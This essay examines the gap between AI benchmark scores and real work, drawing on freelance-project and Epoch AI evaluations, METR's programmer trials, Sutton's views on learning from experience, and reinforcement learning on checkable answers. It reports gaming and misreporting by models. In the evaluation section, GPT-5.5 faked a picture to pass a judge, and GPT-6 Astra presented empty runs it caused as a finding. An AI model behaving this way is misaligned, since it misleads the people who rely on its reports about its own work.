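Success on these projects did not fall as the human working time rose. Current models finish in minutes some work that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. This is further evidence that task length is not the main cause of failure, at least outside software. However, human hours are only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent needs.

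The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, and the attempt shows how a faulty grader can create a gap between scores and real work. The researchers adjusted the judge until it matched human verdicts on four earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of projects. On newer models, it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the rate human evaluators gave it, and Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. A judge could catch that only by opening the 3D model in the proper software.

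Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye found in October 2026 that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. They still counted every one of those tasks as a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

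The next releases also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, and none met the employee standard. Even a model that met it might be unable to replace an employee. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that high scores on the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks would not imply that a profession could be fully automated, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

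### Programmers with and without AI

AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. The 16 programmers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

This result is the best-known evidence that high coding scores had not translated into useful help, but it concerned experts using early-2025 tools. Participants also chose which tasks to submit. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* says that its author, another participant, withheld important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. Large open-ended projects were also left out, although AI might have saved more time on those.

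METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 others, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in completion time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

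The later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because some programmers were unwilling to work without AI. More programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low, but it cannot say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, estimates speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context.

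Self-reported gains are much larger. In a survey published in May 2026, respondents' median estimate was that AI tools tripled their speed and multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 (METR, 2026). They estimated that the tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, although METR was measuring a slowdown among the experts it was studying at about that time. METR's staff, who knew how much people's estimates had differed from measured results, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

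### Marcus on what lies outside the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that these failures are inherent in neural networks. He thinks a network learns statistical associations where a person would learn a rule, so it generalizes well to cases that resemble its training examples and badly to others.

In a small experiment published in 1998, Marcus trained a network to copy binary numbers but gave it only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see a few such examples conclude that the output is the same as the input, and they easily copy odd numbers too. The network copied new even numbers correctly, but it also ended its copies of odd numbers with 0. Each output digit had its own weights, so what the network learned about the other digits did not transfer to the last one, which was never 1 in training. Marcus concludes that AI needs built-in machinery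 for rules and variables, which he would combine with neural networks.

Today's language models can copy an odd number, but Marcus's claim is more general. He argues that a larger training set expands the range of familiar cases and leaves models just as weak outside it. If he is right, failures should move to rarer situations as models improve, which would fit both the rising scores and the strange errors that remain. But if a model succeeds at something new, Marcus can say that the training data must have contained something similar. To make the claim testable, he would have to specify which tasks lie outside the training data before anyone tries them.

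Some recent results count against a strong version of this argument. Zvi reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 controls physical robots better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* says it scored 64.9% on a simulated two-arm robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The newspaper also describes an Anthropic experiment in which the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and built an operating system that starts up on a laptop. Such a project would be nearly impossible if small mistakes were always fatal. However, both accounts come from the developer, and operating systems are a well-documented subject. A model building one can also run the code to check whether it works, which is not possible with a graphic design or a business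 decision.

Defenders of current models also point to fast-growing revenue and wide use. METR cites a statistic that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes about 4% of the commits (recorded code changes) on GitHub, and some programmers have turned down paid work to keep using AI. This makes it hard to argue that the models are capable only on tests. It is weaker evidence that they generalize, because customers can choose the tasks that models do well, check the results, and find a product worth buying even if it fails at half of a job.

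### How far the gap has narrowed

The gap has narrowed since 2025 in that models complete more real work. The best completion rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose about sixfold, and AI tools probably now speed up METR's programmers instead of slowing them down. But models still fail most of the freelance projects, while the same companies' models have reached the top of many tests, so a customer who judged them by those scores would still badly overestimate the work they can do.

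The evidence is consistent with more than one critique. Accumulating errors explain some failures, but not why GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others. Faulty grading and training aimed at tests inflate scores, but neither explains why human judges reject so much of the work. Poor generalization could explain the rejections, which would support Sutskever or Marcus. So could a lack of knowledge about a particular workplace, which would support Patel. Another possible explanation is that good taste is hard to reward in training, a problem developers might overcome without a new learning principle.

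Experiments could separate these explanations. If an agent failed a project, then passed after reading the client's past correspondence, it had probably lacked context. To test generalization, a developer could train a model on half of the index's 23 fields and measure its progress on the rest.

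## Sutton's claim that intelligence must be learned from experience

Richard Sutton thinks that language models are limited because they learn from what people have written, and that an intelligent system must instead learn from the results of its own actions. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, invented several of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He also wrote an essay that many developers of language models cite in support of their approach.

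### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton describes a pattern he sees across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and pleases the researchers. Progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes the program by using far more computing power. The general method can start behind and still catch up because computing keeps getting cheaper.

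The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, search and learning through self-play outperformed approaches to Go based on decades of work on human strategy. Sutton finds the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that developers should build in only the methods for discovering knowledge, not what people have already discovered.

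Many people who build language models think they are following this advice. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that the essay has become "a bit of biblical text" among them. They ask whether a new idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning it will benefit from more computing power, and they take the scaling laws as proof that language models will.

Sutton sees language models as an example of the lesson because they use enormous computing power. But they use it to absorb human knowledge, and the supply of human text is finite. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the lesson. Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* argues on Sutton's behalf that most of a language model's computing power goes into running it for users, and that it learns nothing during that time.

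The essay cannot settle which reading is right, because it contrasts computing power with human knowledge and language models depend on both. It also generalizes from a few fields. Sutton has called it an empirical observation about one period of history, which need not hold for the next 70 years.

### The era of experience

Sutton and David Silver, his former student and a leader of the AlphaGo project, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities. They think it is unlikely to surpass those abilities in important fields, because human data does not contain theorems and technologies that have yet to be discovered. Instead of human data, they argue, a system needs data that improves as the system does, which it can get by acting and observing what happens.

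Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then used reinforcement learning to generate 100 million more, and a formal proving system checked them.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to differ from language models in four ways. One is that agents will learn from a continuous stream of experience, whereas chatbots mostly handle short, separate conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and diet for months and learn which of its suggestions helped. It could also accept a short-term setback for a long-term gain.

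The agent's actions and observations will be grounded, meaning it will interact with its surroundings directly as well as through conversation. It might run code, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Rewards will also be grounded in the consequences of the system's actions, even when people provide them. If an expert scores a cake recipe just by reading it, the system can only learn to write recipes that the expert would approve of. If people bake the cake and report how it tasted, the system can find a good recipe that the expert would have rejected.

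Someone still has to choose the grounded rewards. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines signals to suit the user's goal, so that "improve my fitness" might become a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would then adjust the mixture over time according to the user's satisfaction. This would make the system easier to direct, but its rewards would again ultimately depend on human judgement.

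Finally, planning will not have to follow human reasoning. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and they worry that imitation passes on human errors. A system trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have thought about physics in Newton's terms. To get beyond inherited ideas, an agent needs to test its ideas against the world. It could learn a world model and use it to compare the likely effects of its actions, such as how recommending a gym or a podcast would affect a user's heart rate.

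### The argument about ground truth

Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, rejecting language models even as a starting point. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation. It does not learn what will happen in the world if it says it.
2. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Predicting the next token is not a real goal, because the prediction does not change anything outside the model.
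3. Without a goal, no answer is right or wrong. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that leads to reward.
4. A deployed language model therefore has no ground truth, meaning no outcome against which to check what it said, and so it cannot learn from its normal life.
5. Prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth. If nothing defines the truth, what the model took from text is not prior knowledge that later learning could build on.

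Patel objected to the first step, saying that a model can predict a user's reply if someone asks it to. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said that it would not be surprised if the user replied differently. By surprise he means a change in the learner when a prediction fails. Patel answered that models do change course within a conversation, and that next-token prediction already involves predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it an action rather than the world's response to an action.

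Sutton's argument is weak on pretraining. The training text includes other people's replies, program output and experimental results. A model that predicts these well has learned something about what happens next, though from other people's actions and not its own. Each prediction also has a ground truth, which is the next token in the text.

Sutton's argument is stronger for models after deployment, when their weights are fixed. The remaining dispute is whether adapting within a conversation counts as learning. He dismisses that idea here, but his essay with Silver lists adapting in context as one way a reinforcement learning system can learn.

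Sutton's claim about goals applies best to a model that has only had pretraining. Patel pointed out that a language model trained by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, so it seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but replied that mathematics resembles planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. How much reinforcement learning on checkable answers affects his objection is a separate question.

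### How temporal-difference learning works

Patel asked how a system could learn from a reward that arrives once in ten years, as when a founder sells a company. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a method he published in 1988. It trains a value function, the estimate of future reward that Sutskever also discussed, by comparing each prediction with the one that follows it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

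V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, s, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next one. The reward received between them is r. The discount, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and the step size, α, sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in brackets is the prediction error. When things turn out better than expected, the error is positive and the estimate rises.

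Suppose a program plays a game in which position A leads to position B, and B leads to a win worth 1. It initially assigns both positions a value of 0.5. The discount is 1 and the step size is 0.5, which is large but keeps the arithmetic simple. The value after the game ends is 0.

| Move | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, A to B | 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | A stays at 0.5 |
| Game 1, B to win | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | B rises to 0.75 |
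| Game 2, A to B | 0 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 | A rises to 0.625 |

In the second game, the program learns that A is a good position before that game ends. The positive error also reinforces the move that led from A to B. In the same way, Sutton says, a founder who makes progress becomes more confident of eventual success, and this increase in confidence rewards the steps that led to the progress.

Patel doubted that a signal as small as reward could convey everything a new employee learns about clients and colleagues. Sutton replied that an agent would learn only a little from reward and would learn mostly by predicting what it sees and hears.

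### The four parts of the agent, and OaK

For this reason, Sutton's agent has four parts: a policy, a value function, perception, and a transition model. The policy chooses what to do, and changes in the value function's estimate adjust it. Perception turns the agent's observations into a sense of its current situation. The transition model predicts what will follow from an action and learns from everything the agent observes. It covers simple physics and larger matters, such as how to travel from California to Edmonton.

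OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that develops its own concepts. According to the blogger galtay's notes on Sutton's 2025 keynote, an option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop. Knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options.

Sutton's abstract for his NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, lists five steps for creating these concepts: the agent constructs a feature, sets itself a subtask based on it, learns an option that achieves the subtask, learns a model of that option, and plans with the model. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton showed a video of a baby exploring its toys and asked, on the baby's behalf, whether it could repeat a sound a toy had made. The sound would be the feature, repeating it would be the subtask, and shaking the toy until it makes the sound would be the option. The baby might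 then learn that a parent usually turns round when it does this, and use the toy to get attention. Getting attention could become a new feature, so that simple concepts lead to more complex ones.

Every part of OaK keeps learning, and each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns. Weights that hold settled knowledge should then barely change when the system learns something new. This would protect against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training.

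Nobody has shown that OaK works at scale. Sutton said the main reason he had no large examples to show was that the field still lacked reliable continual learning (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). Researchers must also work out how an agent should generate new features from those it has.

OaK would also have to overcome poor generalization. Sutton agrees with Sutskever about the problem but blames deep learning in general. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, finds a solution to the problems it has seen, and nothing in it favours a solution that will work elsewhere. Sutton told Patel that when networks do generalize well, it is because researchers tinkered until they did. He said the field was not seeing good transfer anywhere, and he made no exception for reinforcement learning. Learning from experience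 would therefore not be enough, so OaK is also meant to learn how to generalize.

### Whether text is a useful start

Patel's main reply is that a system could start as a language model and then learn from experience. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof only if the system sometimes produces one, and a network that started by outputting random tokens would almost never do so. Pretraining makes early successes possible. Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, an analogy he takes from Sutskever. Fossil fuels will run out, but industry could hardly have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels.

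Sutton's objection that text provides no true prior does not refute Patel's argument, because once developers have defined a reward, they can measure whether a model that began with text gets more of it. Patel therefore thinks it matters little whether the result is called a world model or only a model of people. AlphaProof, the best example in Sutton's essay, also began with human proofs.

Sutton accepts that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then add a scalable method. But he says that historically, those who started this way became attached to the human knowledge and lost to people who did without it. Go offers some support, since AlphaGo began with human games and AlphaZero became stronger without them. But starting with human games had not kept AlphaGo from becoming better than any person. A Go program can also play millions of games against itself under fixed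 rules, which a doctor or a manager cannot do.

### Squirrels and school

Patel thought pretraining seemed natural because children begin by imitating. Sutton disagreed, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of the right movements. He considered school an exception that theories of learning should ignore, and remarked that "squirrels don't go to school". He said that researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

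Sutton's point depends on a narrow meaning of imitation. A language model is trained on the exact output it should produce. A child who hears the word "Paris" knows how it should sound, but has to discover which movements of the tongue and throat produce that sound. Khurram Javed, his former student, adds that copying another person's movements exactly would produce a different sound, because the two people's bodies differ.

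This shows that human imitation differs from next-token prediction, but not that people learn little from one another. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. Learning from others may be small compared with everything an animal learns, but it accounts for much of the difference between people and squirrels. Medicine, engineering and most other work that companies want AI to do depend on it.

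### The big world hypothesis and synthetic data

By 2026, Sutton was putting more emphasis on the world's complexity. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab, the company the two men had founded, he explained the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds cannot fully model each other, let alone everything else.

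An agent must therefore rely on approximations. The best approximation suits the part of the world the agent is in, and the agent has to change it when it moves elsewhere or the world changes. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes this more precise by treating the agent as part of its environment, so the environment must have a greater capacity than the agent. The agent may be unable to learn the best fixed solution, and should keep updating an approximate one.

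The hypothesis gives a good reason to expect that no model will be complete when it is released, but it offers less guidance on how the model should keep learning. Notes, a longer context or occasional retraining might cover much of what is specific to one workplace. Javed agrees that some information can stay in the context, but he thinks the weights must change as well. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

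Sutton also uses the hypothesis against synthetic data, the artificial training material developers produce to supplement human text. He calls using such data "a big mistake", because a small program can only generate a small world. Javed argues that human experts still have to decide which data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes like a bat, an expert would first have to work out what the right data looked like, unless the drone learned from its own flights.

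Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, replied that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation and that this has been very effective. Javed answered that teams of engineers have to compare the simulation with real roads and keep correcting it. He does not object to simulators that an agent builds from its own experience and corrects without human help. His argument shows that synthetic data depends on human labour, but not that it fails. A company may find that labour worth paying for, at least in a large market such as driving.

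Researchers who take the hypothesis seriously also need simulated environments in which to test how a small agent copes with a much larger world. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) call for better ones, arguing that existing environments change in unnatural ways and do not capture the problem.

### How far Sutton's position has moved

Sutton spoke more favorably of language models in the Sequoia Capital interview than he had with Patel. He called them an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that fluent use of language makes up "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", though he did not say how one would measure this. He also said that prior knowledge and learning should work together.

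Javed went further and said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, provided the model kept learning afterwards. This is close to Patel's view, except that Javed does not think developers could apply the new algorithms to an existing model. He thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn while it acquired its knowledge.

Sutton has not softened his criticism of current methods in the same way. His essay with Silver states that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already powerful enough to be the foundation for the era of experience, and that the transition is imminent. It also allows an agent to use a language model's reasoning while it plans. However, The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that in July 2026 Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient"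 and said they needed fundamentally new ideas. The essay may have been a compromise, with Silver more willing than Sutton to build on existing methods.

The Decoder also reports that Sutton argued in June that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. OpenAI's models have solved open mathematics problems, which is evidence against his claim if it is about whole systems. Sutton could reply that a proof checker can evaluate the outputs in mathematics, but then his claim would hold only where no such checker exists.

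### What Sutton predicts

Sutton's central prediction is that systems trained from experience will perform much better than language models and replace them, though he thinks language models will have "a good run" first. He hopes to have a far better form of continual deep learning within the next couple of years. This is the second of twelve steps in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), which was meant to cover the following five to ten years. Four years later, he considers that step unsolved.

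Sutton also thinks the core of a generally intelligent agent might fit into about five pages of code, and that future copies will start with what earlier ones have learned instead of retraining on the internet. At MIT he predicted that textbooks will one day teach the approach behind OaK. Patel could accept that prediction, because he thinks that if language models reach general intelligence first, the systems they then build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

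## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers count as experience?

Sutton complains that language models have no goal and nothing to check themselves against. That complaint is harder to apply to a model also trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, because such training looks a good deal like learning from the consequences of one's actions.

### Eight attempts at one problem

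A widely used version of the method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Attempt i has reward r_i and advantage A_i. The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative.

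With eight attempts and two correct answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been about 2.65, so a rarer success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

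The group's mean replaces the value function, which earlier methods trained as a separate model. Training therefore takes much less compute, but every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a mistake that the model later fixed, training reinforces the mistake along with the fix. A good value function would have lowered its estimate when the mistake happened, as in Sutton's temporal-difference learning.

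### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in a verdict is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed per bit | Groups of eight with mixed results |
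|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 4 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 12 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 | 0.8% |

At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, more than 99% of groups contain no success, and GRPO gets no training signal from them. In pretraining, a model with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 receives an average of 2.8 bits from every token, whereas a reinforcement learning attempt at a hard problem can run to 10,000 tokens and provide at most one bit.

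Bits measure how unpredictable a signal is, not how useful it is. Much of what a model learns from a page of text concerns wording and names, while the verdict on an answer concerns exactly what the developer wants. Developers can also choose problems that the model sometimes solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that, for the same number of attempts, problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results in all three of its model settings.

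The arithmetic would not surprise Sutton, whose proposed agent learns mostly by predicting what it observes. When a model trained with GRPO runs a program and reads the output, the training changes how likely the model is to write the same tokens again, but it does not teach the model to predict the output.

### Silver and Sutton's own criteria

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to have four features, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers comes closest to matching one of them, grounded rewards. A proof passes or fails the check regardless of what an expert thinks of the idea behind it. But people usually choose the problems and write the checks.

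A model that runs code and reads the error messages is also acting and observing, though in a limited environment that a developer built. The reward doesn't require it to reason as people do, although pretraining on human text strongly shapes its attempts. The method falls furthest short on the continuous stream of experience, because each problem is a separate episode and learning stops when the developer releases the model.

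Silver and Sutton could hardly dismiss the method altogether, because AlphaProof, the main example in their essay, uses reinforcement learning on answers that a program checks.

### New ability, or ability the base model already had

Even if this counts as experience, the model may learn little from it beyond what it learned in pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model's success rate on a problem is p, its chance of solving that problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

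A base model might solve problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, for an average pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) of 6%. If training raises A to 80% but reduces B to zero, pass@1 increases to 40%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

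The base models might have guessed some answers correctly, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had answered 25 problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. The researchers concluded that current methods make good solutions more frequent but do not extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. They suggested that one cause might be the lack of extended interaction with an environment, which is close to Sutton's diagnosis.

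Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change the result. Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training did let models solve a wider range of problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both effects in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained two open models on 48,000 mathematics problems, which usually raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a task the base models rarely solved, training raised the pass@1 of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

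Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 answers to each question. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. They think training mainly changes how often a model picks each strategy it already has. That can widen the model's range if a rare strategy becomes common, or narrow it if a useful one disappears.

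Other work from 2026 shows why averages are misleading here. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during training, but the model lost other problems it could solve before, and the total hid both changes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features connected with reasoning that had no measurable role early in training but a clear one by the end.

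The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. If a proof needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it is now useful to someone who can make only one attempt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning lets models reach previously inaccessible solutions in this way. The claim that a model can never go beyond its base model looks wrong, though Yue and colleagues' result still describes much of what ordinary training runs do.

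### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a counterpart to the scaling laws of pretraining. After experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they described the pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the computing power spent, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. C_mid is the value of C that brings half of the possible gain. If B is 1, ten times C_mid brings 91% of the gain and a hundred times brings 99%. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, performance closely matched a curve the team had fitted to the early stages alone.

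So developers can forecast the gains, but the gains level off. That is less damaging than it sounds, because any curve for a fixed set of problems must flatten as the pass rate nears 100%. The ceiling also depends on the model and the training recipe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that a larger model in these experiments needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match one with 8 billion parameters. A developer that reaches the ceiling can use a better base model or find harder problems. But somebody has to keep supplying those problems, whereas Sutton's agent is supposed to meet new ones simply by living in a world bigger than itself.

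Extrapolation is also less dependable outside the training subject. Cheng and colleagues used fitted curves to predict performance later in training, and the accuracy of their predictions varied with the mix of training problems and the field they tested.

### Mathematics in 2026

The strongest evidence for the method comes from reports that models have solved open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had reason to be wary of such claims. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

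Bloom views the 2026 results very differently. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) count it among a few AI solutions that mark a "watershed moment". They also list what such announcements usually leave out, including the failures, the cost and the amount of human help.

For the FrontierMath Erdős test, Bloom picked 68 important Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)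 records that 17 had been solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone, and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the output into 372 families of related results. The families include partial results and alternative proofs, so 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate, but the model evidently failed on most of the problems.

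In late November, only about 42% of the main results had been formally checked with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because a sign error in one affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof.

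A Lean proof can also be sound without matching the paper it accompanies. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a Cambridge study which found that the two do not correspond. Anders Hansen, who led the study, still thinks that the Lean code solves the problem. Nobody outside a small circle can check OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, because the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

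The most thoroughly checked of the famous results is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it proves the right statement. Several independent checkers had already accepted it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches and does not yet understand all of the argument.

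Together, these results are strong evidence that a system that starts from human text can get beyond what people already know. It is less certain how much reinforcement learning contributed. Pachocki associates OpenAI's solutions with a better pretrained model, and outsiders cannot run a pass@k comparison because the companies keep their base models private. Some solutions are also less original than they first appear. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of ten results OpenAI announced in August used recent ideas from the literature without properly citing them.

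### Tasks that no program can grade

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean, so it matters whether training on mathematics and programming improves other skills. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, mathematics training always improved mathematics. On many other tests, scores for Qwen and Google's Gemma moved in opposite directions after training on the same problems. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming but not consistently better at other tasks. The models were small and the training runs short, so the results don't rule out that a large developer could do better with a wider mix of tasks. But they do show that improvement in the training subject doesn't reliably predict improvement in others.

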